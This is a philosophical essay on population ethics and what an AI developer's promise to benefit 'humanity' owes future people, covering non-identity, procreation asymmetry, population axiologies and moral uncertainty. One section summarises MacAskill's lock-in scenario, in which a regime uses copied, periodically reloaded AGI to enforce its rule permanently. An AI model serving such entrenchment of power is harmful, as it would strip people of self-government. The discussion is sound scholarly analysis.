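*The Value of Existence* (Arrhenius and Rabinowicz 2015) defends the claim that existing can be better for someone than not existing. John Broome had argued that this claim leads to absurdity. If it is better for a woman that she exists, then it would have been worse for her if she had never existed, but then there would have been no one for it to be worse for.

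They reply that "better for" relates two states of affairs and a person. Since the woman exists, all three are there, and we can truly say that her life is better for her than non-existence. If she had never existed, the person would be missing and the relation would not hold. So it doesn't follow that never existing *would have been* worse for her.

The comparison still seems odd, because she has no level of well-being in a world without her. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz suggest imagining a guardian angel who cares only about her. The angel would prefer that she have a good life rather than none, and no life rather than a wretched one. They admit that this could be circular if caring "for her sake" just means caring about what is better for her. They also admit that their view, with a few modest assumptions added, leads to what Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion, that some enormous population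 with lives barely worth living would be better than a smaller one with excellent lives. Some philosophers take that as a reason to deny that existence can be better for anyone.

Even if Arrhenius and Rabinowicz are right that existence can be a benefit, their view makes it harder to explain what is wrong with an early launch. On their view, the launch that led to the tyranny benefited the people who live under it, just as, Parfit points out, depletion would benefit the people of the depleted centuries. A developer could then claim to have benefited future generations through almost any launch that left them with tolerable lives. Critics of the launch would also have to compare how it benefited these people with how a delay would have benefited others.

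### Harm without a comparison

Some philosophers define harm without comparing a person's condition to what it would otherwise have been. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* describes Elizabeth Harman's view that an act harms a person if it causes them pain, disease, disability or another bad state, even if they could not have existed without it. In an example from Seana Shiffrin, someone drops a gold bar from the sky as a gift and it hits the recipient on the head. The blow harms the recipient even though the gift leaves them better off overall.

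Benefits might also be non-comparative, meaning that something can benefit a person without making them better off than they would otherwise have been. Jeff McMahan holds that a life worth living is good for the person who has it, and that whoever causes the person to exist confers an "existential benefit". Parfit adopted the idea in 2017 and defended it by analogy with harm. If we cause a man called Sam to exist and to suffer for fifty years, that is bad for Sam, even though he would not otherwise have existed. If causing someone to exist can be bad for them, it would be strange if it could not also be good for them.

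On Harman's view, the directors may have harmed the woman in 2200 if the regime they helped to bring about imprisons her. That seems right, but the view implies that too many acts are harmful. Everyone born after 2100 will feel pain and die on either schedule, so the early launch and the delay would both contribute to bad states for billions of people. To prefer the delay, the board would still have to compare the two and show that the delay leads to fewer or milder harms.

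Two cases in Parfit's later paper sharpen the difficulty. Any child Sarah conceives will have a disease that kills at forty, after a life well worth living. Clare's child will have the same disease if she conceives now, but if she waits two months she will have a different child, who will live to eighty. Most people think Sarah may have her child and Clare should wait. Yet if Clare conceives now, she will treat her child exactly as Sarah treats hers, so the objection to Clare's choice must concern the other child she could have had rather than anything she does to the child she has.

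A developer deciding when to launch is usually in Clare's position. If every possible schedule led to the same disappointing twenty-second century, there would be no reason to criticize the company that launched first. The reason against launching early is that more care would probably have led to different people being born, with better lives.

### Rights that do not depend on who is born

Perhaps everyone has a right not to live under tyranny, whoever they turn out to be, and a developer wrongs later people by putting that right at risk. Someone can violate a person's right without leaving that person worse off. In a case the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes from James Woodward, a ticket agent refuses to sell a man a seat because of his race, and the plane then crashes and kills everyone aboard. The agent wronged the man even though the refusal happened to save his life.

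Parfit raises two doubts. The woman's right could never have been fulfilled, because she could only have existed under the regime. And people who are glad to be alive may waive such a right. Parfit describes a man, born when his mother was fourteen, who wrote an angry letter to *The Times* after a politician welcomed a fall in teenage pregnancies. His early years had been hard, but he was glad to be alive and did not think his mother had wronged him. Others might feel differently, so Parfit allows that rights may provide some objection.

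David Velleman denies that people waive anything by being glad they were born. He seems right at least about people under a regime that could shape their wishes, because their contentment would be poor evidence that they had waived anything.

The principle that it is wrong to create anyone whose rights others will violate can also blame the wrong people. It implies that an enslaved couple who cannot escape wrong their child by having one who will also be enslaved, which is hard to believe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a proposal that handles this case better, which says that the wrong is exploiting future people by treating them unfairly compared with existing people. The couple exploit nobody, but a company that takes this year's revenue and leaves the danger to people in the next century might well be exploiting them.

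Rights cannot explain every loss, however. In Lesser Depletion, one version of Parfit's example, the later people live much better than we do, though not nearly as well as others would have lived if we had conserved resources. Nobody plausibly has a right to be even better off than that. If a rushed launch led to a world twice as good as today's when a careful one would have led to a world ten times as good, the people in it could hardly say that anyone had violated their rights. Yet a promise of long-term benefit seems to cover this kind of loss.

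### Comparing whoever lives later

The remaining option is to compare the people who would live on one path with those who would live on the other. Parfit proposed a principle, labeled Q, for cases in which both groups are the same size. Under Q, the outcome is worse if the people who live have a lower quality of life than those who would have lived instead, even if no individual is worse off.

Parfit tested the idea on two medical programs, only one of which a health service can afford. One tests pregnant women for a condition that would disable their children and treats those who have it. The other tests women before they conceive and advises those with an untreatable but temporary condition to wait two months. Each year, either program would lead to 1,000 more healthy births and 1,000 fewer births of disabled children. Treatment in pregnancy makes particular children better off, while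 waiting means different children are born. Parfit judged the programs equally worthwhile and so held that it makes no moral difference whether the same people exist in both outcomes.

Parfit had expected most people to agree, but conceded in 2017 that they did not. Many take the middle position that we have some reason to prevent bad lives in the further future, but a weaker reason than if we would be making those same people worse off. A director who held this view could give a person in 2200 less weight than a patient today, but still some weight.

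Principle Q covers only cases in which the same number of people would live in either outcome, and a launch date surely affects how many people are born as well as who they are. Often nobody can predict whether a delay would raise or lower that number. Parfit thinks we may then treat the numbers as equal, which seems reasonable for a board considering a year's delay.

Q's verdict also follows if "her child" means whichever child a woman has, but Parfit thinks this only looks like an explanation. In that sense, Clare's child will be better off if she waits, and "the people of 2200" will be better off if the developer tests for longer. A general shows military skill by always making his side the winning side, but not if he does it by changing sides whenever he is about to lose. Similarly, making "her child" better off by having a different child does not appeal to any familiar moral principle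 about benefiting people.

That is a good reply if the question is what we owe to particular people. It is less convincing when a company has made a promise, because people often make promises to whoever fits a description. Suppose a college promises to support its poorest student every year, and its trustees squander the money. If the poorest student in 2200 gets nothing, the trustees have broken the college's promise, even if that student would not have existed had they spent the money properly.

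Anthropic's promise is to "humanity", which is also a description. Keeping promises is a familiar moral principle, so a director who accepts reading 2 doesn't have to solve the non-identity problem before taking the people of 2200 into account. The promise adds no reason to consider them if "humanity" means only people alive today, and it doesn't establish what a company that had promised nothing would owe them.

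In 2017 Parfit preferred a more ambitious "wide" person-affecting principle, on which one outcome is in one way worse than another if it benefits the people in it less than the other would have benefited the people in the other. The principle is still about what is good for people, and it applies whether or not the two outcomes contain the same number of people. But it relies on existential benefits, so additional good lives count in an outcome's favor, which brings the principle close to reading 3. Someone who wants to stay with reading 2 can compare how well things go for whoever lives later.

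### How a bad outcome could last

If reading 2 gives a developer reason to care how later people fare, the strength of that reason depends heavily on how long the effects of the developer's decisions last. Lock-in is therefore the main worry. *AGI and Lock-in* (Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, 2022) defines a feature of the world as locked in at a certain time if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain before then and far less uncertain afterwards. Values become locked in worldwide when every powerful actor holds values from a much smaller range than was possible before, and none is likely to leave that range.

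Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay in the *Better Futures* series by the philosopher William MacAskill, recounts an argument that AGI could let a government make its constitution last forever. In the example, a government that dominates the world trains an AGI to understand its constitution and to have enforcing it as a goal, then gives that AGI control of the police and the army, which by then consist of machines. The government stores copies of the AGI in many places so that no accident can destroy them all. As the working systems learn and change, it reloads the original to check that they still have the same goals. MacAskill compares this with being able to summon the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton whenever a court disagrees about the American constitution.

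Values could also last without an enforcer. Death has always limited how long a ruler's values prevail, but a ruler who could upload a copy of his mind would not have to die. MacAskill imagines Stalin doing this in the 1950s and then staffing the Politburo and the army with copies of himself. Rulers might also design future beings, including biological children, to approve of the regime, which would then need no surveillance. Even a well-meaning generation might fix its own moral views in its successors, so that children would no longer reject some of their parents' mistakes.

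AI could affect future people without causing extinction. In *Introducing Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) argues that improving the future we get if we survive deserves roughly as much priority as surviving. He thinks that it has greater scale and is more neglected, though it is probably harder to make progress on. Part of his argument is that other civilizations might replace ours if we went extinct. He puts the chance that another species would eventually rebuild a civilization on Earth at more than half, provided most other mammals survive, and the chance that aliens would otherwise settle our region of space at about half. If such civilizations would be as good as ours, preventing human extinction might be worth about 75% less than it seems. But a company that promised to benefit humanity can hardly count nonhuman civilizations toward that promise.

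### How likely lock-in is

MacAskill estimates that the variance in the future's value (how widely the possible outcomes are spread) will fall by about a third this century. Most of that fall would come from causes other than extinction or an AI takeover. If so, events in the lifetimes of people now alive will determine a good part of how the future goes.

Sceptics reply that effects usually fade over time. Empires and religions that seemed permanent have fallen or changed beyond recognition, and very little that anyone did in the year 1000 has had a predictable effect on how good life is today. MacAskill answers that past instability doesn't guarantee future instability, just as a roulette ball bounces unpredictably until it settles in a slot. Rulers lost control because they died, their heirs disagreed with them, or rivals or new inventions upset their plans. Advanced AI might remove all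 of these causes, and new technology would stop disrupting a society once it had discovered nearly everything there is to discover.

This shows that history is a weak guide, but it does not show that lock-in is likely, because the scenario depends on several assumptions. AGI has to arrive fairly soon and greatly speed up the development of other technologies. Somebody has to be able to give an AGI a precise goal and keep it fixed through endless retraining, and some of the essay's mechanisms depend on future advances in understanding these systems. Either one power must dominate the world or several must be secure enough to keep outsiders from interfering. Those in charge also have to want permanence. In *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, a summary for Forethought's newsletter, MacAskill is "not very confident" that such events will occur, but thinks they are likely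 enough to be worth working on.

The enforcement scheme also has a weakness. Reloading the original AGI can reveal whether its successors have drifted, but the original would have to apply an old constitution to circumstances that nobody imagined when it was written. Even if we could consult James Madison about the US Constitution, he would be of limited use in a dispute about who owns an asteroid. A regime might preserve the text perfectly while its meaning slowly changed.

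The definition also makes lock-in easier to predict than the word suggests, because it requires only a large fall in uncertainty. MacAskill accepts that there is no sharp line between lock-in and other lasting effects of past events. Lock-in might include one country coming to dominate the world instead of another, even if its government keeps changing for thousands of years. So the probability of an eternal tyranny could be much lower than the one-third estimated for lock-in.

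Even if lock-in is likely, a developer might not know how to prevent a bad one. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* finds the arguments "surprisingly robust" but suspects many of the proposed interventions would have no effect, and expects them to help on average only if much of the future becomes fixed this century. That uncertainty is a reason for a developer to prefer precautions that would also help if lock-in never happens, such as testing whether a model would assist someone trying to seize power.

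On reading 2, a small probability can still matter a great deal. In the example of the board that can cut the risk of lock-in from 3% to 2%, suppose that the regime would last a thousand years and that 100 million people would be born under it each year. The one-point reduction would then spare, on average, a billion of those 100 billion people from living under it. Different people would be born under the two schedules, but the board can still compare how the people of each century would fare.

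### Extinction on the same reading

Reading 2 counts extinction as bad only for people who actually live, and none of these replies changes that. On the extinction path, nobody would be alive in 2200 to have their rights violated, and the board would have no quality of life to compare with that of people on the other path.

Parfit opens his 2017 paper with a peaceful extinction, in which everyone chooses a treatment that lets them live for a thousand years but leaves them unable to have children. If an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone, nothing has gone wrong. Parfit thinks that conclusion is deeply mistaken, but the wide principle that explains why goes beyond reading 2.

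In a violent extinction, reading 2 would also count the deaths of children born since the launch. If an AI takeover left survivors, reading 2 would count its harms for even longer, because the survivors' descendants would have to live under it.

Leaving out the generations that extinction would prevent can change a board's priorities. Suppose the board can fund only one project, which would cut by one percentage point either the risk of the thousand-year regime or the risk of an extinction that would kill 8 billion people. On reading 2, the first option would spare a billion people on average from living under the regime, and the second would prevent 80 million deaths on average. If life under the regime would be bad enough, the board should work on the regime first, even though people under the regime would at least have lives and extinction would leave nobody.

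## Whether possible people give reasons to avoid extinction

Reading 2 gives no weight to the generations that extinction would prevent. A developer who wants to count that loss needs reading 3, which includes possible people, or reading 4, which treats humanity as a continuing whole.

Reading 3 requires a way to compare outcomes with different numbers of people. Philosophers call a rule for doing this a population axiology. They have proposed several, which rank outcomes differently even in very small cases.

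### One example under the main rules

Suppose we can measure how good a life is for the person living it with a number, called welfare, and that a life is worth living if its welfare is above zero. Ten people are alive, and nobody will follow them unless they make a sacrifice. Each of the ten will have a welfare of 8 if they refuse and 7 if they agree, but if they agree, 20 more people will live, each with a welfare of 6. Delaying a powerful AI model for safety testing is similar, because present people give something up and other people get a chance to exist.

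The philosophers Greaves and Ord, in *Moral uncertainty about population axiology* (2017), give formulas for most of the rules in this table.

| Rule | What it adds up | Refuse: 10 people at 8 | Agree: 10 at 7, 20 at 6 | Better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total | Everyone's welfare | 80 | 190 | Agree |
| Average | Everyone's welfare, divided by the number of people | 8 | 6.3 | Refuse |
| Critical level of 3 | Each person's welfare minus 3 | 50 | 100 | Agree |
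| Critical level of 6 | Each person's welfare minus 6 | 20 | 10 | Refuse |
| Present people only | Welfare of those alive now | 80 | 70 | Refuse |
| People who exist on every option | Welfare of those who will exist whatever happens | 80 | 70 | Refuse |
| People who will actually exist, if the ten refuse | Welfare of the ten | 80 | 70 | Refuse |
| People who will actually exist, if the ten agree | Welfare of all thirty | 80 | 190 | Agree |

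On the total view, the value of an outcome is the sum of everyone's welfare. The sacrifice takes 10 points from the ten people and adds 120 for the newcomers, so the total rises. On the average view, the value of an outcome is its average welfare, which the newcomers lower even though their lives are good.

On a critical-level view, each life counts for its welfare minus a fixed amount α. An outcome is worth n × (w − α), where n is the number of people and w is their average welfare. Supporters set α above zero so that adding a life barely worth living doesn't improve the world. In the example, the sacrifice is worth making only if α is below 5.5.

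The average view may in practice give a reason to avoid extinction, even though it appears indifferent. The average covers everyone who ever lives, including the roughly 100 billion people born so far, most of whom were poor by modern standards. Greaves and Ord point out that further generations at today's living standards would raise it. Because the average includes so many past lives, the average view evaluates adding one more generation almost as a critical-level view would if α were the average welfare of everyone so far.

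The other rules are versions of the person-affecting view. They add up welfare as the total view does, but leave some people out. If we count only present people, the sacrifice is a loss of 10 points. But Greaves points out in *Population axiology* that this rule makes us indifferent between a future in which everyone is blissful and an equally large one in which everyone is in agony, provided that none of them is alive yet. The rule is very hard to believe as a theory of what matters, and Greaves finds few if any serious defenders of it.

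We could instead count only the people who will exist whichever option we choose, including future people whose birth doesn't depend on us. In the example, these are still just the original ten. But suppose we add a third option, which gives the ten 7.5 each and the same 20 newcomers 1 each. The newcomers won't exist if the ten refuse any sacrifice, so their welfare doesn't count, and the third option is better than the one that gives the ten 7 each and the newcomers 6. If refusing becomes impossible, the newcomers will exist either way, so their welfare counts, and the option that gives them 6 each is better, with a total welfare of 190 rather than 95. It is odd that our reasons to care about 20 people should depend on whether we had another option that we didn't take.

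Counting everyone who will actually exist makes the right choice depend on the decision itself. The newcomers will exist only if the ten agree, so agreeing is right if they agree, and refusing is right if they refuse. The rule therefore can't help a board decide how to vote.

### Making happy people

People put up with these difficulties because they want to preserve an idea Jan Narveson expressed in 1973, in a line Greaves quotes: "We are in favour of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people."

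Most people who like this slogan aren't neutral about creating miserable people. A couple who know that any child of theirs would have a short life of constant pain have a strong reason not to conceive, but a couple whose child would be happy don't seem to have a matching reason to conceive. Philosophers call this the procreation asymmetry, and *A Portable Defense of the Procreation Asymmetry* traces it to a 1967 article by Narveson. If it holds, the happiness that unborn people would have had is no reason to prevent extinction, and reading 3 loses its main support.

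The slogan is hard to state precisely. If "neutral" meant that adding people leaves the world exactly as good as before, then adding 20 people at level 6 and adding the same 20 at level 7 would result in equally good worlds. But the second world is better for all 20. John Broome, who made this argument, also considered a more careful version of the slogan, in which the larger and smaller worlds can't be ranked, so neither is better and they aren't equally good.

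Broome objected that this kind of neutrality is "greedy" because it can cancel out real losses. Suppose ten people each have a welfare level of 8, and 20 more people are added at level 5 without affecting the ten. If adding people is neutral, the result is no worse than the start. Then each of the ten drops to 7 and each of the 20 rises to 6. This is surely an improvement, since the same 30 people now have more welfare in total, 190 instead of 180, and share it more equally. But if the first change made things no worse and the second made them better, the final world can't be worse than the original one. We therefore can't say that the two changes together made things worse, even though each of the original ten lost a point and the added people were supposed to count for nothing.

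A director who likes Narveson's slogan therefore can't conclude from it alone that a delay is a net loss whenever it makes present people worse off in some way. That conclusion also needs one of the stricter rules, which have their own problems.

Johann Frick has the best-known defense of the asymmetry. In *Conditional reasons and the procreation asymmetry* (2020), he argues that our reasons to give people good lives are conditional on their existence, and compares procreation with promising. People have a reason to keep the promises they make, but no reason to make promises just to keep them. Similarly, if we create someone, we have a reason to see that their life goes well. Creating a miserable person violates that requirement, while creating a happy person and creating nobody both satisfy it.

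This theory fits reading 2 well. Bykvist and Campbell (2025), in *Frick's Defence of the Procreation Asymmetry*, criticize it but think it more plausible than earlier attempts. *Against Conditional Beneficence* finds three conceptual errors in it, including Frick's use of "state-regarding reasons" for two different things.

The comparison with promises may also be circular. Keeping a promise usually just avoids a wrong, so an unmade promise is no loss. Defenders of reading 3 and their opponents disagree about whether a good life is like that or is good in its own right. Parfit's argument that existence can be good for a person if it can be bad for them also remains unanswered.

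A worse problem is that the asymmetry seems to make extinction desirable. Suppose a million people will live in the future, 999,000 with wonderful lives and 1,000 with miserable ones. If the misery counts against creating them and the happiness doesn't count in favor, it would be better if none of them lived. The argument applies to any realistic large future, because each will include some terrible lives.

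Pummer, in *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem*, tries to avoid antinatalism, the view that having children is wrong, by distinguishing reasons that require an act from reasons that only permit it. On his view, future suffering can require us not to create people, while future happiness can only make creating them permissible despite the suffering. Mogensen, in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, also denies that the asymmetry supports antinatalism. If Pummer is right, a developer may help to bring about later generations, but their happiness doesn't oblige it to.

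### The repugnant conclusion

The total view also has an awkward implication, which Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion. It implies that a large enough population of people whose lives are barely worth living would be better than any given population, however large and happy. For example, ten billion people with a welfare of 8 have a total welfare of 80 billion, but more than 800 billion people at 0.1 would have a higher total.

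The average view avoids it, but has an implication that many people find worse. If ten people each have a well-being of 8, adding one person at −2, whose life is worse than nothing, lowers the average to about 7.1. Adding 20 people at 6 instead lowers it to about 6.7. The average view therefore implies that creating one person who suffers is better than creating 20 people with good lives, which philosophers call the Sadistic Conclusion.

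Critical-level views face a milder version of both problems. They imply that a huge population with lives just above the critical level is better than a small one with excellent lives, which is less troubling if the level is high. But raising the level means that a wider range of decent lives count as making the world worse, and adding enough of those lives would be worse than adding one person in torment.

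Another proposal counts each extra person for less as the population grows. The value of an outcome is then w × g(n), where g rises with the number of people but stays below a ceiling. If the ceiling is 1, the 800 billion people at 0.1 are worth less than 0.1 in total, however many more we add. In large populations, though, this rule behaves much like the average view, and it also leads to the Sadistic Conclusion.

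Arrhenius (2011), in *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics*, proved that no rule can satisfy all of the following conditions, which are simplified here.

1. If two populations are the same size, and everyone in one of them is equally well off and better off than anyone in the other, that population is better.
2. Making one person slightly better off is not worth reducing some large enough number of people from excellent lives to lives barely worth living.
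3. Making one well-off person slightly worse off is acceptable if it raises enough worse-off people to the same level.
4. Some number of terrible lives would be no better to add than any number of lives worth living.
5. Some number of excellent lives would be at least as good to add as a certain number of terrible lives together with any number of lives barely worth living.

The fifth condition is weaker than a requirement to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion. Someone could accept that a large enough population of barely good lives is better than a population of excellent ones, but deny that this holds if the larger population also includes many tormented people.

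The proof derives contradictory rankings of two populations, Mixed and Drab. Mixed contains many excellent lives and some terrible ones. Drab is enormous, and every life in it is barely worth living. Starting from Mixed, condition 4 lets us replace the terrible lives with a vast number of lives barely worth living. Condition 3, applied repeatedly, then lets us lower the excellent lives until they too are barely worth living, as long as each step raises enough of the others. The result is Drab, which must therefore be at least as good as Mixed.

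A second argument from Mixed contradicts the first result. Condition 2 implies that Mixed is at least as good as a population in which the terrible lives and some of the excellent ones have all become barely worth living. Condition 5, together with condition 2, implies that this population is at least as good as one in which a vast number of lives barely worth living replace the remaining excellent ones. If everyone in this last population is slightly better off than the people in Drab, and the two populations are the same size, condition 1 implies that it is better than Drab. Mixed is therefore also better than Drab.

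The argument assumes that if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. A few philosophers would give up this assumption. Arrhenius replies that similar theorems about what we ought to choose hold without it. Those theorems lead to a situation in which every available action is forbidden.

Other critics question the conditions. Thomas (2018) argues that some of Arrhenius's theorems use a supposedly egalitarian condition that doesn't match egalitarian intuitions, and that the others depend on an assumption about the structure of welfare that we can't take for granted. Knutsson rejects the idea that one person's happiness can make up for another's suffering, and so doesn't think a satisfactory theory has to allow it. Greaves notes that one can also avoid every theorem of this kind so far by accepting the Repugnant Conclusion and its close relatives.

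That option has become more respectable. In *What should we agree on about the repugnant conclusion?* (Zuber, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2021), 29 researchers, among them Broome, Greaves, MacAskill and Ord, agreed that a theory isn't inadequate just because it leads to the Repugnant Conclusion. Some of them accept the conclusion, others are unsure, and others doubt that it makes sense. The signatories chose to sign, so the list doesn't measure opinion in the field. But the theorems give their position some independent support, because if every theory has an implication that seems unacceptable, that kind of implication can't rule out a theory by itself.

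A developer can't dismiss reading 3 just because one version of it leads to the Repugnant Conclusion, and reading 3 doesn't commit the developer to the total view. A developer launching an AI model is choosing between a higher and a lower chance that there will be later generations at all, not between ten billion excellent lives and a trillion drab ones. If those later lives would be good, the total view, critical-level views with a modest α, and even the average view can all favor the higher chance.

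### Humanity as something to preserve

Many people who don't care about creating happy people would still hate to see humanity end. Frick (2017), in *On the survival of humanity*, offers an explanation that supports reading 4. He argues that humanity has final value, meaning it is valuable for its own sake, somewhat as a great work of art or a wonder of nature is, and that the appropriate response to such value is to try to sustain it. That doesn't require us to make as many happy people as possible, just as someone who loves elephants can want the species to survive without wanting ten times as many.

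In Parfit's case of peaceful extinction, where people simply stop having children, nobody is worse off, but on Frick's view something valuable has ended.

The essay *'Humanity'* discusses a case Frick imagines, in which separate generations each start from scratch, not knowing that the previous one existed. Frick thinks that the species survives but that much of what we mean by "humanity" is lost. If so, a catastrophe that left a few thousand survivors with no knowledge of the past could be nearly as bad as extinction on reading 4, even if their descendants repopulated the planet.

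It is much less clear how heavily reading 4 should weigh in a decision. On the total view, we can calculate how many later lives would make up for a death today, but we have no such way to weigh humanity's final value against individual lives. We don't let people die to save a painting. Humanity is surely worth far more than a painting, but a board can't work out from that how many patients may miss a cure for humanity's sake. However, this value presumably doesn't double when the number of possible future people doubles, so it need not outweigh everything else, as the value of future lives can on the total view.

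In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), Samuel Scheffler argues that humanity's survival matters to the lives of people who already exist. He asks readers to imagine that they will live out a normal lifespan, but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after they die. He also considers a world in which everyone has become infertile, so that humanity dies out without anyone dying early. Scheffler expects that many activities would seem pointless in both cases. A researcher would have little reason to start on a cancer treatment that would take decades to develop, and even pleasures that have nothing to do with the future might lose some of their appeal. He concludes that we depend on strangers who don't exist yet more than we usually realize, because much of what we value now makes sense to us only if people will come after us.

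We can only guess how people would react, and some would probably go on enjoying gardening and chess. But if Scheffler is broadly right, present people have a large stake in having successors, and even a developer that accepts only reading 1 should take that stake into account. It differs from an ordinary preference about descendants, such as a grandmother's wish that her family will prosper after her death, because in Scheffler's cases people's own lives become emptier while they are still alive.

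We can separate these reasons by changing the story. Suppose extinction is certain but nobody knows. People still expect humanity to continue, so their lives don't become emptier in the way Scheffler describes, but the grandmother still won't get what she wants. Now suppose everyone stops caring about what happens after they die. The grandmother's reason disappears, but Frick's remains, because humanity would still be worth preserving.

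Handfield thinks the main reasons to prolong the species come from the attachments and projects of its last few generations. There may also be impartial reasons, but Handfield expects these eventually to favor hastening extinction, which would leave our descendants torn between the two kinds of reasons. If Handfield is right about the main reasons, a developer deciding today should give most weight to those attachments if it thinks present people might be among the last generations.

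### What people think about extinction

In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) tested whether people consider extinction uniquely bad. They asked 1,251 people in Britain and 855 in the United States to rank three outcomes by how bad they were: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone. Participants who gave the expected order then judged whether the difference in badness was greater between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third. The first difference involves four times as many deaths as the second, so someone who chooses the second must think that extinction involves some further loss.

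The researchers varied the question between groups. One group read about zebras instead of humans, and another about a catastrophe that makes people sterile instead of killing them. A third was reminded to consider the long-term consequences. A fourth read that humanity would have a very long and far better future unless everyone died. The table gives the share in each group who thought the second gap was bigger.

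| Version of the question | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Humans die | 23% | 19% |
| Zebras die | 44% | 35% |
| Humans become sterile | 47% | 29% |
| Reminder of long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
| Excellent long future | 77% | 67% |

The sterilization version is the most relevant here because it involves no deaths but still prevents future generations from existing. In that version, nearly half of the British participants found total sterility uniquely bad. The effect was weaker in the United States, where the difference from the original question narrowly missed statistical significance.

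The large effect of an excellent future suggests that people care how good the lost lives would have been, as reading 3 implies. But participants in that version were also told that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture forever, so someone who cared only about humanity's achievements, as on reading 4, could have given the same answer. In a separate study, Schubert and colleagues asked 183 Americans more directly whether a happy person coming into existence makes the world better. The average answer was 4.45 on a scale from 1 to 7, close to neutral, although people who said yes were somewhat more likely to find extinction bad.

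People who work on a problem may see it differently. Among people who named reducing existential risk as their most important cause, 24 of the 28 who answered the original question found extinction uniquely bad without prompting. Such people might join an AI company because of its mission, so its staff could sincerely believe that everyone understands "humanity" as they do.

Later work suggests that people are concerned about extinction but don't make preventing it their top priority. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola et al., 2026) reports five studies from the United States and China. In three surveys, between 66% and 70% of participants thought extinction within the next century would be bad, and 7% to 9% thought it would be good. The reasons Americans endorsed most strongly were the loss of all human progress, a failure of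 our duty to protect future generations, and the pain of those who die. The first seems closer to reading 4 than to reading 3.

Of 185 Americans the researchers surveyed, 63% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be society's very highest priority. But when another 251 Americans ranked it against seven other issues, it came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. The typical American put the chance of extinction this century at 5% but thought it would have to reach 30% before reducing it should be the top priority. In China the figures were 15% and 40%.

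Coleman and colleagues then tried to change these priorities. They first asked some participants how likely the death of everyone in a city of a million people would have to be before preventing it became the top priority. This cut the typical threshold for human extinction from 20% to 9.5%, but participants didn't rank extinction any higher relative to other issues. Ten to fifteen minutes of training in multiplying probabilities by stakes didn't raise its priority either.

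These participants may care more about people who are suffering now, a possibility the researchers say they did not examine carefully. The surveys date from 2022 to 2024, so they may not show how people feel after two more years of rapid progress in AI. Still, they give some evidence that most people would want a developer that promises to benefit humanity to take extinction very seriously, but wouldn't necessarily accept that it outranks everything else.

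### Deciding while unsure

A director who is still unsure which view is right could act on whichever theory seems most likely. Greaves and Ord argue against this because, when there are many theories, the most likely one might have only a 10% chance of being right, and acting on it might be wrong according to all the others.

They prefer to treat moral uncertainty like uncertainty about facts. We multiply how much better or worse an option is under each theory by our confidence in that theory, then add the results. Suppose a director is 90% confident that only present people count and 10% confident in the total view. In the example with the ten people, the sacrifice is worse by 10 points on the first view and better by 110 on the second. Its expected value is 0.1 × 110 − 0.9 × 10, or 2 points, so the director should favor the sacrifice despite thinking it is probably a mistake.

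With more people at stake, even less confidence is enough. Greaves and Ord consider a sacrifice of 0.1% of the present generation's lifetime welfare that lowers the chance of imminent extinction by one in 100,000. They assume 7 billion new people per century for a million years, or 70 trillion future lives, and the result depends heavily on this estimate. The reduction in risk is then worth 700 million lives on average, while the sacrifice is equivalent to losing 7 million. The net gain on the total view is therefore 99 times the loss on the present-people view, so someone only slightly more than 1% as confident in the total view as in the present-people view should make the sacrifice.

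This calculation needs a common scale. The total view and the present-people view give the same value to improving a living person's life, so we can use that as the unit. The total and average views share no such obvious unit. In the small example, the sacrifice is better by 110 on the total view and worse by about 1.7 on the average view. But we could multiply every number on the average view by 100 without changing how it ranks the options, and it would then outweigh an equally likely total view.

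The main objection is that whichever theory involves the largest numbers determines the decision. Greaves and Ord take this seriously and compare it with a puzzle in which a mugger promises any reward you like in exchange for your wallet. However little you believe the mugger, a large enough promised reward makes handing over the wallet look worthwhile. They also agree that no one should set cats on fire because of a minuscule chance that doing so is wonderful.

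They reply that many serious philosophers hold the total view, so an honest inquirer should probably give it and its critical-level relatives at least a 1% chance of being right, which isn't minuscule. Acting on a 1% chance is more like insuring a house than like paying the mugger. Acting on the total view here also doesn't require anything monstrous, since reducing the risk of extinction is a goal most people already share. Even so, they allow that someone could reasonably reject the whole method because of this result.

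A large future population could also be a reason against survival. If future lives turned out to be mediocre, a critical-level view with a high α would count each of them as a loss, and trillions of them as an enormous loss. Greaves and Ord acknowledge this. They doubt that the case against survival would keep growing with the possible population on any other serious theory, but it seems to do so on a strict version of the asymmetry. If future misery counts and future happiness doesn't, a larger future is worse because it contains more miserable people. A director who gives that view a few percent credence would have to weigh a huge expected loss against a huge expected gain, and the result would depend on small differences in confidence that nobody can justify.

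The problem is sharper for a board than for a single person. Greaves and Ord suggest that their method could also apply to groups whose members disagree. Suppose a board of ten directors faces the small example, and nine count only present people while one accepts the total view. If each has an equal say, the arithmetic is the same as before, and under this method the board should do what the one director wants. The other nine would probably object. They could insist on rescaling the theories so that the gap between the best and worst options is the same size on each. They would then win by nine to one, but they would win by the same margin if the sacrifice allowed 20 trillion people to live instead of 20, and it is hard to believe that the number should make no difference.

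## How many future people there could be, and how much they weigh

The weight of possible people in a board's calculations depends on how many there could be. The number matters most on reading 3. On reading 2 it affects only how bad a lasting tyranny would be, and on reading 4 it may hardly matter.

### Estimates of the future population

The United Nations' population projections stop at 2100, so Szczepanski (2026), in *Two-Thirds of the World Doesn't Exist Yet*, had to extend them to 2150 to study the long-run effects of tobacco policy. Estimates of the whole human future go far beyond what demographers can project. They multiply a guess about how long civilization will last by a guess about how many people could live in each century.

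In *The case for strong longtermism* (2021), Greaves and MacAskill start with the typical lifespan of a mammal species, about a million years. If humanity lasts that long, with 10 billion lives a century, there will be 100 trillion (10¹⁴) future lives, about a thousand for each person who has lived so far. They then take larger scenarios from Newberry's *How many lives does the future hold?* (2021), in which civilization spreads into space or includes digital minds (conscious minds that run on computers).

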